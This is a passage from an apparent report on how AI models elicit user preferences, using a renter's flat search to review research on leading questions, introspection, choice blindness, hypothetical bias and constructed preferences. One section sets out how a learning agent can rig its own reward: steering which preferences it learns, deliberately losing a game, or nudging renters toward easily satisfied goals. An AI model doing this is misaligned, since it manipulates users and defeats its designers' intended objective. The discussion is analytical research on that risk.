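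This evidence is less informative about shopping or flat-hunting, where the published effects are larger but registered trials are lacking. It also comes mostly from short questionnaires, not from long conversations with an assistant that then makes recommendations. If the effect occurs in those conversations too, it makes it harder to check an interview against later behaviour. A renter who has told an assistant that they would choose a short commute may become slightly more likely to choose one, which would make the interview look more accurate than it was.

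### When a system gains from the answer

The distortions described so far are accidental, but a system could also have an incentive to steer people's answers if its score depends on how well it satisfies the preferences it learns. It could raise that score by finding better options or by getting people to state preferences that are easy to satisfy.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse an agent that learns its goal and pursues it at the same time. A reward function, which plays the role of a utility function here, gives a number to every complete course of events. The agent maximises

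average over courses of events of (reward under the function it learned in that course of events)

Their example is a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer as final. Becoming a banker is the easier goal and brings a reward of 10. Becoming a doctor brings a reward of 1. Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what the parents would say:

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
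| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both say the same, and either career is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to name either career, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A learning process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the average reward function it expects to learn. In the third case they can, because the child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

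Uninfluenceability is stricter. It requires that some fact about the world determines the right reward function, and that the agent's actions only provide evidence about this fact:

P(R | history) = sum over possible worlds of P(R | world) × P(world | history)

Here R is a reward function. When the parents agree, their shared opinion is such a fact, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. When they answer independently, they may disagree, and the right career then depends on whom the child asks. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the second case shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

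The difference matters because an unriggable process can still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides which side a chess program plays, and the program is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, the program can reverse the reward so that it gains when its opponent wins. It does so because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The process is still unriggable, because the chance that the program will be rewarded for a white win stays at 50%.

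Riggable learning can lead an agent to choices that are worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career is right. In the third case, the child still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father gives only 1. But if the outcome is scored as though banking were the right career, asking the mother gives 9 points and asking the father gives 10. If it is scored as though medicine were, they give 0 and 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes a choice that is worse by every standard. Under any riggable process, the best policy does make such a choice for some relabelling of the reward functions.

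They also trained simple agents on a grid of 12 squares, where an agent could visit either parent before collecting money or a stethoscope. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent got its highest score by never asking. Until it asked, it treated both careers as equally likely to be right, so going straight for the money earned it 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, where 0.1 is the penalty for a step. Scored as if doctor were the right career, that choice was worth −0.1, while going straight for the stethoscope would have earned 0.9. In another version, the agent walked to the mother to hear an answer that was already certain, because the answer affected its score only once it heard it.

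The Bayesian systems described earlier are uninfluenceable in theory, because they treat the renter's weights as already fixed. The commute question is equally likely to move the probability that the renter hates commuting from 50% to 90% or to 10%, so the average stays at 50%. But this holds only if the response model is right. If an opening price of $30 produces higher answers than one of $20, and the model ignores this, the choice of opening price changes the average result.

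An assistant that plans with the same mistaken model can't foresee this effect, so it has no reason to exploit it. The risk is greater if developers train the assistant by reinforcement learning on real conversations and reward it when people say they are satisfied. The assistant could then learn by trial and error that certain opening questions make renters say they care mostly about rent, a preference that may be easier to satisfy than a wish for a quiet street near the office. Armstrong and colleagues demonstrated the incentive in theory and in a toy environment, but did not test assistants that talk to people.

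Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent's influence. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself, but it gains nothing by doing so if the goal is the reward that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on. For the renter, the target could be the answers they would have given to a standard questionnaire. The assistant could still ask its own questions, but it would use the replies only as evidence about those answers.

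Someone still has to write the standard questionnaire, which will contain its own anchors. The remedy also makes the system harder to correct later, because the designers must decide in advance what counts as the right answer. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

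## Do people know what drives their own choices?

Even an assistant that never asks a leading question depends on how well its users know themselves, especially when it asks direct questions. To answer "How much does the commute matter to you?", a renter has to know how they use rent and commute to decide. Many psychologists have argued that people can't observe how they decide and make up a plausible answer instead. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) found that people often know their decision process well, at least when they choose from a table that labels every feature.

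### The case against self-knowledge

The sceptics' most famous evidence comes from a study described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In what was presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

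Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a choice by looking for a plausible cause, so they might say they chose a stocking for its knit but not for its place on a table. The same habit can lead people to name causes that had no effect. In another of their experiments, some students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating.

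Nisbett and Wilson argued that an accurate report doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a plausible guess will sometimes be right, and that the report has to be more accurate than an outsider's guess based only on a description of the situation. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows applied this test to women who read a job applicant's file and rated her. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how each detail had affected their ratings.

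For ratings of intelligence, these reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Outsiders who had never seen the file did about as well as the readers on all four ratings. The readers seemed to be applying a common theory of what makes someone look intelligent. But each correlation is based on only five details and compares average reports with average effects, so it can't show whether any individual reader was right about herself.

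Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own feelings, evaluations and plans better than an observer does. On their account, the renter can say which flat they prefer but can't reliably say why.

### Explaining a choice you didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

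Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, or at most 26% counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something. They noticed swaps between very different faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. Their reasons for the swapped faces were as confident, detailed and emotional as their reasons for faces they had chosen. Some people mentioned a feature that only the swapped face had. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they now held was not smiling. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

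Some participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite to mention it. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out, but later work casts doubt on that. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed unreliable. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people detect some swaps without reporting them, and concludes that people are less blind than the original study suggested.

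If a user doesn't correct an assistant's mistake, that is a problem whether or not the user noticed it. If the assistant records the wrong flat as the renter's choice and asks what they liked about it, the renter may give a convincing explanation, and the assistant may learn weights from that explanation. Choice blindness also makes it less certain that a real person would have objected to the false "You mentioned" claims in the experiments by Bose and colleagues, although people may take more care over a home than over a stranger's photograph.

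### When giving reasons changes the answer

Asking for reasons can also change the preference that the system is trying to measure. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about an unrelated decision. The students who wrote about the unrelated decision agreed more closely with trained experts' rankings (a correlation of 0.55) than those who analysed their reasons (0.11), according to *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract in The MIT Press Reader from a book by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks.

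Wilson and Schooler then asked 243 students to choose between college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both exercises made students' choices agree less with expert opinion. The researchers suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to criteria that aren't the best, and that rating many attributes makes the options look more alike. An assistant that asks a renter to score every feature of every flat could have the same effect.

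Expert opinion is an odd standard for taste, however, because a student who likes a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) acknowledge that a changed attitude might be better informed, though they argue that the change can do harm. Newell and Shanks point out that the students' ratings closely matched the reasons they had written, so the students did know what those ratings were based on. Most of the students had tasted all five jams before they wrote anything, which gave them time to confuse the jams. In an early version of the study, five people gave their reasons after each jam and agreed better with the experts, but that is too small a group to be conclusive.

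Designers don't need to decide which judgement was better. If the renter analyses their reasons when an assistant asks but chooses on impulse at a viewing, the interview may have measured a preference that plays no part in the choice.

### Were the sceptics right about the stockings?

Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014), dispute the standard reading of the stocking experiment. The shoppers usually examined the stockings from left to right. If each shopper switched to the next pair unless it seemed worse than the one before, they would always end up with the last pair, because the pairs were identical. A shopper who claimed to have judged quality would then be right, and position would matter only because it set the order of the comparisons. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where it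 would be strange to say that Thursday unconsciously influenced the choice.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the same experiment, likewise argues that researchers have confused a decision process with its causes. People could be aware of how they decided without knowing what led them to decide that way.

This is a fair objection, but the interviewers never asked shoppers whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, so nobody knows if they used such a rule. The shoppers were also wrong to think that one pair was better. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply more generally that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. Either way, the order in which an assistant shows flats can affect the renter's choice, and the renter can't be relied on to report this.

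Newell and Shanks have a stronger case on how much weight people give to each piece of information. Early studies found poor self-knowledge here too. When 13 stockbrokers said how much they relied on various facts about a company, their answers correlated at only 0.34 with the weights that researchers inferred from their judgements. But people may know more than such ratings show. In one study that Newell and Shanks review, doctors made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 charts of weights and picked the three that looked most like their own. The chart based on their own decisions was among the three 48% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

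Recognising a chart is easier than producing accurate numbers. In two other studies they describe, weights inferred from people's judgements almost always predicted further judgements better than the weights people stated, though the stated weights did contain real information.

### Comparing reports with 100 choices

Morris and colleagues tested people's self-knowledge on the kind of decision a flat-hunting assistant deals with. Their five studies had 1,144 participants, all American adults. In three of the studies, 723 people each made 100 choices between two options. Two of these studies used hypothetical rental homes and the third used real films. The film choices had a small consequence, because each participant then had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

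A table showed nine attributes of each option. For homes, these included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice, so that they would read the table. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report on it.

After the 100 choices, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute on a 100-point scale. They also ticked the attributes that had counted at all and named the one they had used most, since someone who looked only at size would have no finer weights to report. The researchers separately fitted several models of decision-making to each person's choices. They then calculated the correlation between that person's reported weights and the fitted ones. These were the averages:

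| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Each person's top three attributes only | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |

About half the people in the home studies, and 15% in the film study, relied on a single attribute. They could get a perfect correlation just by naming it, and most of them did. The second row leaves these people out, which lowers the averages only slightly. The third row removes the credit people get for knowing which attributes they ignored, and the correlations for homes remain high.

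These results are impressive, but the correlation can be high even when people misreport a weight by enough to matter to a renter. Suppose the fitted weights are 0.8 for rent, 0.4 for the commute and zero for seven other attributes. The renter correctly reports that the other seven don't matter, but gives rent and the commute 0.8 each. The correlation is 0.94, yet the reported weights imply that a commuting minute is worth $40 a month instead of $20. The average error across the nine weights is 0.04, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average error in the real studies was larger, at 0.12 to 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films.

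### Could an outsider have done as well?

Morris and colleagues also ran a version of Nisbett and Wilson's outsider test. They showed each of 421 new participants all 100 choices made by one original participant and asked them to estimate that person's weights. Only the outsiders earned a bonus for accuracy, yet their average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the 0.80 and 0.57 of the people who had made the choices.

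This test is harder to pass than the 1977 test, in which outsiders had only a summary of the situation. People who were guessing from common beliefs, or inferring their reasons from their own choices, should have done no better than outsiders with the same evidence. The results therefore suggest that people have some direct awareness of how they choose.

Participants could instead have drawn on private facts about themselves, such as having once hated living in a small flat. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains their whole advantage over outsiders. People with more experience of choosing homes or films did not report their weights more accurately, and outsiders did not estimate someone's weights better when they resembled that person in age, background and so on. The researchers accept that neither finding rules the explanation out.

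Specialists had expected a much lower correlation. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. Their mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, predicting 0.32 on average.

### Knowing how you decide

People were less accurate about their method of deciding than about their weights. The researchers described three shortcuts and asked participants whether they had used each one:

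- choosing by a single attribute
- treating all the attributes that count as equally important
- noting which option is better on each attribute, but not by how much

According to the fitted models, only 40% of participants used none of these shortcuts. Depending on the study, between 35% and 47% correctly reported whether they had used each of the three, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. The decision scientists predicted this well, with an average prediction of 36% for the home studies. Participants were again more accurate than the outsiders, but by a smaller margin than for weights.

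These mistakes matter because a linear utility function can represent the first two shortcuts but not the third. It can give all but one attribute a weight of zero, or give several attributes the same weight. But suppose the renter only counts which flat is better on rent, commute and size:

| | Rent | Commute | Size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

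A renter who picks whichever flat is better on two out of three attributes may choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function can produce this cycle, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. An assistant that assumes the renter weighs everything up carefully will treat one of these choices as a mistake.

The accuracy of people's reports about what drove their choices ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested whether attention tests, reasoning tests, or questionnaires about how much insight people thought they had into themselves could predict who would be accurate, and none of these measures did. An assistant therefore can't find out whose self-reports to trust by asking people how well they know themselves.

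### Why the findings conflict

The stocking experiment and the home studies measured different influences. Morris and colleagues randomised each home's position on the screen, so any tendency to favour one side would have averaged out over the 100 choices and had little effect on the fitted weights. The two findings are compatible if people know how much they cared about a home's size but, like the shoppers, don't notice the effect of position.

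The home studies also made it easier for participants to know what drove their choices. Everything they could report on was labeled in a table they had just used 100 times. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be accurate when the real causes are noticeable and plausible and few false ones compete with them. But they did not expect people to be more accurate than outsiders who had seen the same choices.

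A renter viewing a real home doesn't have a complete table of its features, and may respond to the afternoon light or the agent's manner but give the kitchen as the reason. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of influences that nobody has spelled out for them, and that the weights people use in artificial choices based on such tables may differ from the ones they use in life.

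Labelling the attributes doesn't guarantee that people know which ones drive their choices. In a student thesis on food, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods with nine attributes, then rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the attribute estimated to have influenced their choices most, compared with about 11% expected by chance. But 27 choices provide little evidence about nine weights, so the estimates may be wrong for some participants who did know their top attribute. Morris and colleagues used 100 choices because their simulations showed that they needed a large number. Food could also be a harder case, if habit and taste influence people in ways they don't notice.

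### Which questions are worth asking?

The evidence best supports asking people which features matter to them at all. Many people choosing homes cared about only one feature and could name it, so an assistant could start by asking a renter whether any single feature would decide their choice. If the renter says rent, the assistant can check this with a few comparisons and need not ask ten questions about kitchens and parking.

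Ratings of importance are a good starting point for the posterior, but they don't replace comparisons well. A renter can be nearly right about all nine weights and still be wrong by a factor of two about the one ratio that determines which of two flats suits them better.

An assistant should rely less on what people say about how they choose. It can test how they choose by changing the size of one difference between the options. If a renter prefers the closer flat when it costs $50 more, the assistant can raise the price gap to $300 and then $600. A renter who never switches either values a short commute very highly or isn't paying attention to the size of the price gap. Comparisons that vary the commute instead can help show which.

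An assistant can test whether the order of the flats affected the renter's choice by showing the same flats in a different order. Asking the renter is of little use, because the stocking shoppers answered that question confidently and their answers did not reveal the effect.

Asking renters why they chose a flat can still reveal needs the assistant didn't know about, such as space for a dog. It is safest to ask after the choice, so that the search for reasons can't alter it. The assistant should treat the answer as a suggestion to test, and should show the renter the flat it recorded as their choice in case it recorded the wrong one.

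Timing may matter for questions about weights too. Participants in the home studies reported on choices they had just made, whereas an assistant usually asks what matters before the renter has compared anything. Morris and colleagues note that their results don't show whether people can predict how they will choose in future. A renter who has just judged ten pairs of flats can at least describe those judgements, so it makes sense to ask for importance ratings after some comparisons. But even a renter who describes those hypothetical choices perfectly might choose differently when actually signing a lease.

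## Do people do what they say they would do?

Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would do or pay and what they do or pay when the choice is real. Even people who know their own reasons well can show it, because a hypothetical choice has no consequences for them.

### Measuring the gap

To measure hypothetical bias, researchers offer the same good twice, ideally by the same method, once with real payment and once without. They then divide one average by the other:

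ratio = average amount people say they would pay / average amount they really pay

A ratio of 1.5 means that people overstated what they would pay by 50%.

The version with real payment needs a procedure in which participants do best by answering honestly. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) describes a common one. A participant names the most they would pay for an item, such as a mug, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the participant's figure, they must buy the mug at that price; otherwise, they can't buy it. If someone who values the mug at $5 names $8, the only effect is that they may have to buy it for more than $5. If they name $3, they may miss the chance to buy it for $4.

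### How large is it?

Four reviews give quite different averages. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) included only studies that used the same method with and without payment. Penn and Hu looked through more than 500 articles for *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (2018). Their figure below comes from a university news release, Crane's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018). The other two reviews are by Kanya and colleagues (2019) and by Schmidt and Bijmolt.

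| Review | Evidence | Stated amount divided by real amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 studies, 83 comparisons | mean 2.60, median 1.35 |
| Penn and Hu | 131 studies | about 2 |
| Kanya and colleagues | 50 papers, 159 comparisons | simple mean 3.2, pooled estimate 1.79 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 studies, 115 comparisons | 1.21 |

Much of the spread comes from a few very large ratios. The highest in the review by Murphy and colleagues is 25, which pulls the mean far above the median, so the median better represents a typical study. Schmidt and Bijmolt left out two extreme results and averaged the logarithms of the ratios, which gives large ratios less influence. They also covered only private goods and services, whereas Murphy and colleagues included public goods such as environmental protection, where people may overstate more.

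For an ordinary purchase, 21% is a reasonable first guess at the overstatement, but it may be too low for a flat. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more overstatement for specialty goods, the kind people make a special effort to find. Experiments may also understate the problem. Wuyang Hu, who co-wrote the 2018 review, told Crane that even the "real" spending should be treated with caution, because people in a mock shop may know that someone is watching them.

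The reviews are less reliable about what makes the bias larger or smaller. Murphy and colleagues found more bias in studies of students, though they couldn't separate this from the effect of answering in a group. Schmidt and Bijmolt found less bias among students, and Penn and Hu found students no less reliable than other people.

### Are choices between products more accurate?

Many market researchers believe people answer more truthfully when they choose between products than when they are asked to name a price. A direct question draws attention to the price and may tempt people to bargain, while a choice between products resembles shopping. Schmidt and Bijmolt cite a pricing textbook that calls the results of direct questions "at best useless".

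In their own results, however, direct questions overstate real payments less than indirect methods do. Their model predicts that direct questions overstate payments by 9% for everyday goods and 28% for specialty goods, compared with 19% and 40% for indirect methods. They suggest that people who face a long series of choices may make the first one almost at random and then stay consistent with it, which makes their preferences look stable without making them accurate. People may also compare one price with another and pay little attention to what the product is worth to them.

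However, some of the extra 10 percentage points may come from a change of method and not from the missing payment. Of the 115 comparisons, 30 used an indirect method for the hypothetical answers, but only nine used one for the real payments. So in at least 21 cases, the researchers compared hypothetical choices between products with real payments in something like an auction.

Murphy and colleagues avoided this problem and found less bias with choice-based methods. But they counted a yes-or-no question about a single price as a choice, whereas Schmidt and Bijmolt would count it as a direct question. Penn and Hu also associate choice experiments with less bias. It is still unclear which format is better, but we have no reason from this evidence to think that pairwise comparisons are free of the bias.

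### When the average is right but the weights are wrong

Some hypothetical answers predict later choices well. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants in 30 economic tasks first said which way they were leaning, with no money at stake. In the group that then decided without further influence, these leanings predicted the choices in every task, and the link was statistically significant in 29. But participants chose soon after stating their leanings, so some may just have wanted to be consistent.

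The evidence on attitudes to risk is mixed. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) warns against relying on hypothetical gambles to learn users' attitudes to risk. It cites a 2002 experiment by Holt and Laury, in which people became more cautious as the stakes rose, but only when the money was real. *Identifying the Impact of Hypothetical Stakes on Experimental Outcomes and Treatment Effects* (Fitzgerald, 2024) reports that more recent studies have found no significant difference between real and hypothetical stakes for risky choices or for choices between money now and money later.

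Fitzgerald argues that studies comparing what people say with what they do often test the wrong thing. They compare average answers, but researchers usually want to know how much something changes the answer, such as how much more people will pay for a product with a certain feature. Stated answers can have the right average but still get this difference wrong. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments and found that the bias in the average and the bias in the difference sometimes had opposite signs.

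An attribute weight is a difference of this kind. Suppose renters say they would pay $2,500 on average for a set of flats, and they really would. They could still overstate the value of a balcony by $30 and understate the value of a short commute by the same amount. A check on the average rent would miss both errors, and the assistant would recommend the wrong flats.

### Why answers and actions differ

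Economists and psychologists have proposed many causes for the gap between what people say they would do and what they do. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues review these causes in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*. The causes work in different ways and don't all push answers in the same direction.

The simplest reason people don't always do what they say they would do is that they face no penalty for a wrong answer. A renter can say they would pay an extra $200 a month without checking their bank balance or thinking hard. If they suspect that landlords will use the answers to set rents, they may instead pretend to care more about price than they do. Someone who wants a new park has a reason to exaggerate how much they would pay for it, because the city might then build it at other people's expense.

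Social desirability bias affects answers about some attributes more than others. People like to appear generous or responsible, so they may exaggerate how much they would pay for a well-insulated building, but they have no such reason to exaggerate the value of a dishwasher. This distorts the ratio between the weights given to the two attributes as well as their size.

A hypothetical question also leaves out the situation itself. When people are calm, they have difficulty predicting what they will do when they are frightened, tired or in pain, which psychologists call the "hot-cold empathy gap". In one experiment, people said they would give up more money to spare someone else mild electric shocks than they gave up when the shocks were real. Missing pressures can also make stated values too low. Haghani and colleagues quote a 2019 paper which reports that, in most studies, travellers put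 a substantially lower value on saving time in surveys than their real journeys imply. One possible reason is that people aren't stuck in traffic when they answer the survey. A renter might therefore overstate the value of a balcony and understate the value of a shorter commute in the same interview.

Finally, people may mean what they say and then not do it, because they forget, put it off or find that it takes too much effort. Experiments in which people pay on the spot leave little time for this, so the ratios above mostly leave this gap out. Webb and Sheeran (2006) estimated its size in a meta-analysis of 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. In a group where half the people intended to do something and half did it, changes of this size would raise the share who intended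 to do it to about 75% and the share who did it to about 64%. This is better evidence than a correlation between intentions and behaviour, because the experiments changed the intentions.

### One mouse or five

Researchers can rarely make a moral dilemma real, but *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) did so using mice. First, 208 students read ten hypothetical dilemmas modelled on the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. They rated how morally appropriate each sacrifice would be on a five-point scale.

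One to two weeks later, 192 of these students made a real choice in the laboratory, one at a time. Each saw a cage with five mice and a cage with one, both wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter said the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

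Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse experiment and said whether they would press the button. Of these, 66% said they would. Among the students who faced real mice, 84% pressed it (p = 0.017).

The ratings also seemed to predict the imagined choice better than the real one. Each extra point on the five-point scale multiplied the odds of saying they would press the button by 2.14 among students who imagined the mice, and the odds of actually pressing it by 1.35 among students who faced them. The second effect was not statistically different from zero (p = 0.41). Personality measures that earlier research had linked to answers on such dilemmas, including psychopathy and empathy, did not predict the real choice either.

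The ratings did predict how students experienced the decision. Those who had been more willing to approve a sacrifice felt less doubt and discomfort, and if they pressed the button, they pressed it sooner. But Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have "little predictive value for actual behavior". If they are right, this is a serious problem for systems that learn moral preferences from questions like the kidney comparisons used by Keswani and colleagues, where the answers don't affect whether any patient gets a kidney.

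### Objections to the mouse experiment

The study drew several published criticisms, to which Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied. Evans and Brandt pointed out that one result can be significant and another not, even when the two do not differ significantly from each other. They compared the two groups directly and found no significant difference in how well the ratings predicted the choice. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real choice, which includes the 2.14 from the imagined one.

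Bostyn and Roets accepted this point but said that their study was far too small for such a comparison. They added that the group with real mice was large enough for at least a 97% chance of detecting an effect as strong as 2.14. That seems too high, since the chance was about 56% judging by the uncertainty in the published result. Only about 30 students refused to press the button, so there was little variation for the ratings to predict. The experiment therefore can't show whether the ratings predict behaviour weakly or not at all.

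In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford objected that the researchers never asked whether pressing the button would be morally right, in either version of the mouse dilemma. Students judged what was appropriate in the ten ratings, but with the button they decided what to do. A student could think it wrong to shock the single mouse and still do it. So the experiment may have found a gap between judging and acting rather than between imagined and real cases. Bostyn and Roets did not answer this directly. The objection doesn't explain why more students pressed the button than said they would, since both figures are about actions.

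Colman and colleagues also had evidence of a shift in the opposite direction. In their earlier study, participants could click a switch to save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal, at the cost of one other child's meal:

| Participants | Said they would click | Clicked when it was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British | 91% | 80% |
| Chinese | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets replied that this was a very different decision. They pointed out that the experiment itself had provided the meals, so the children gained overall whatever participants did, and that the consequences came weeks later on another continent. If they are right, no fixed correction will work for hypothetical answers about sacrifice, because the direction of the error depends on the case.

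Another objection was that the students may not have believed in the shocks. When asked, only 12 said they had been certain that no shock would come. Leaving out the sceptics did not change the results, and most students had felt very uncomfortable. But on average, students said they had been 55% sure that the mice were safe, so the "real" choice was partly hypothetical for many of them.

Plunkett and Greene also pointed out that psychologists mostly use such dilemmas to study how people think, for example why they react differently to two versions of a story, rather than to predict what an individual will do. Bostyn and Roets agreed that the dilemmas are useful for this purpose even if they can't predict behaviour. But a system that acts on a person's moral preferences also needs to predict what that person will do.

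### Why more questions don't help

Asking more questions reduces random errors because they tend to cancel out. A bias that affects every answer in the same direction doesn't cancel. Suppose our renter would really pay at most $60 a month for a balcony but overstates this by 21%, the average in the review by Schmidt and Bijmolt. Their answers then centre on $72.60, which is $12.60 too high. Each answer also has a random error with a standard deviation of $20, independent of the others. If the assistant averages n answers, its typical error is

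√(12.60² + 20² / n)

Two flats are identical except that one has a balcony and costs $68 a month more. The renter would be better off in the cheaper flat, but the assistant recommends the one with the balcony whenever the average answer is above $68.

| Number of answers | Random error in the average | Typical total error | Chance of the wrong recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $20.00 | $23.60 | 59% |
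| 4 | $10.00 | $16.10 | 68% |
| 25 | $4.00 | $13.20 | 87% |
| 100 | $2.00 | $12.80 | 99% |

The total error falls, but never below $12.60. The assistant also becomes almost certain to recommend the wrong flat, because the random errors that sometimes led it to the right one have disappeared.

Choosing the questions well has the same effect as asking more of them. If one rule for choosing questions yields as much information from 25 answers as a simpler rule yields from 100, the assistant becomes confident in its estimate of $72.60 four times as fast. Information gain can't show whether that estimate is wrong, because uncertainty can fall without the estimate getting any closer to what the renter would pay.

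An assistant can't detect overstatement from hypothetical answers alone. A renter who would pay $72.60 and honestly says so gives the same pattern of answers as one who would pay $60 and overstates it by 21%. Bayes' rule can't distinguish these two explanations from the answers, because both predict them equally well. Testing the assistant on further hypothetical questions, as in the GATE experiments, doesn't help, because those answers have the same bias. Pooling answers from thousands of people removes individual quirks but keeps any bias they share.

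The assistant can still make some decisions correctly despite the bias. If the renter overstates everything by 21%, a balcony worth $60 to them and a dishwasher worth $40 come out at $72.60 and $48.40. The assistant still picks the balcony when both flats cost the same, and can go wrong only when it weighs a feature against rent. But if the renter exaggerates only what makes them look good, they might say that a well-insulated building is worth $75 when it is worth $50 to them. The assistant will then wrongly prefer insulation to the balcony even at equal rents, however many questions it asks.

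The assistant could divide every stated amount by 1.21, but that would be right only for someone whose bias matches the average. It would also lower the estimated value of a shorter commute, which people may already understate. To find out how much this renter overstates, and about what, the assistant needs evidence besides hypothetical answers, such as a choice that has real consequences for the renter.

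## Are there settled preferences for a question to find?

Correcting the renter's answers for hypothetical bias makes sense only if there is a true figure to recover, such as the $60 a month they would pay for a balcony. Someone who has never had a balcony may have no such figure until the assistant asks. Psychologists call a preference "constructed" when a person forms it while answering or choosing and had no settled preference before.

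Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, described this idea as a main theme of two decades of research on decisions. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, trace it to Fischhoff (1991) and to Bettman and colleagues (1998), who argued that people build preferences from what they encounter along the way. People can still want things before anyone asks. A renter can be certain that they dislike long commutes without having a set amount they would pay to save each minute.

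### Two bets and two answers

The best-known evidence comes from pairs of bets that Slovic and a colleague devised in the early 1970s. This is one of them:

| | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing | Loss | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | 1% | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | 67% | $2 | $3.94 |

When people choose between two such bets, most take the safe one. But many of the same people name a higher price for the long shot when they price each bet separately.

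Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.80 and the long shot at $5. If each price is the amount of cash they value as much as the bet, the long shot must have the higher utility. But their choice implies that the safe bet does, so no single utility function can produce both answers.

A likely explanation is that people pay more attention to the chance of winning when they choose, and more to the size of the prize when they name a price. Random mistakes alone would not easily explain the reversals, because most go in the same direction. The reversals violate procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking should give the same ranking. If the ranking depends on the method, Slovic asks, "how can preferences be defined and in what sense do they exist?"

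The assistant could run into the same problem. When comparing two flats, a renter might choose the one near work, then name a higher maximum rent for the larger one further out. Asking more questions of either kind would make the assistant surer of the ranking that kind produces, but wouldn't show which ranking to act on.

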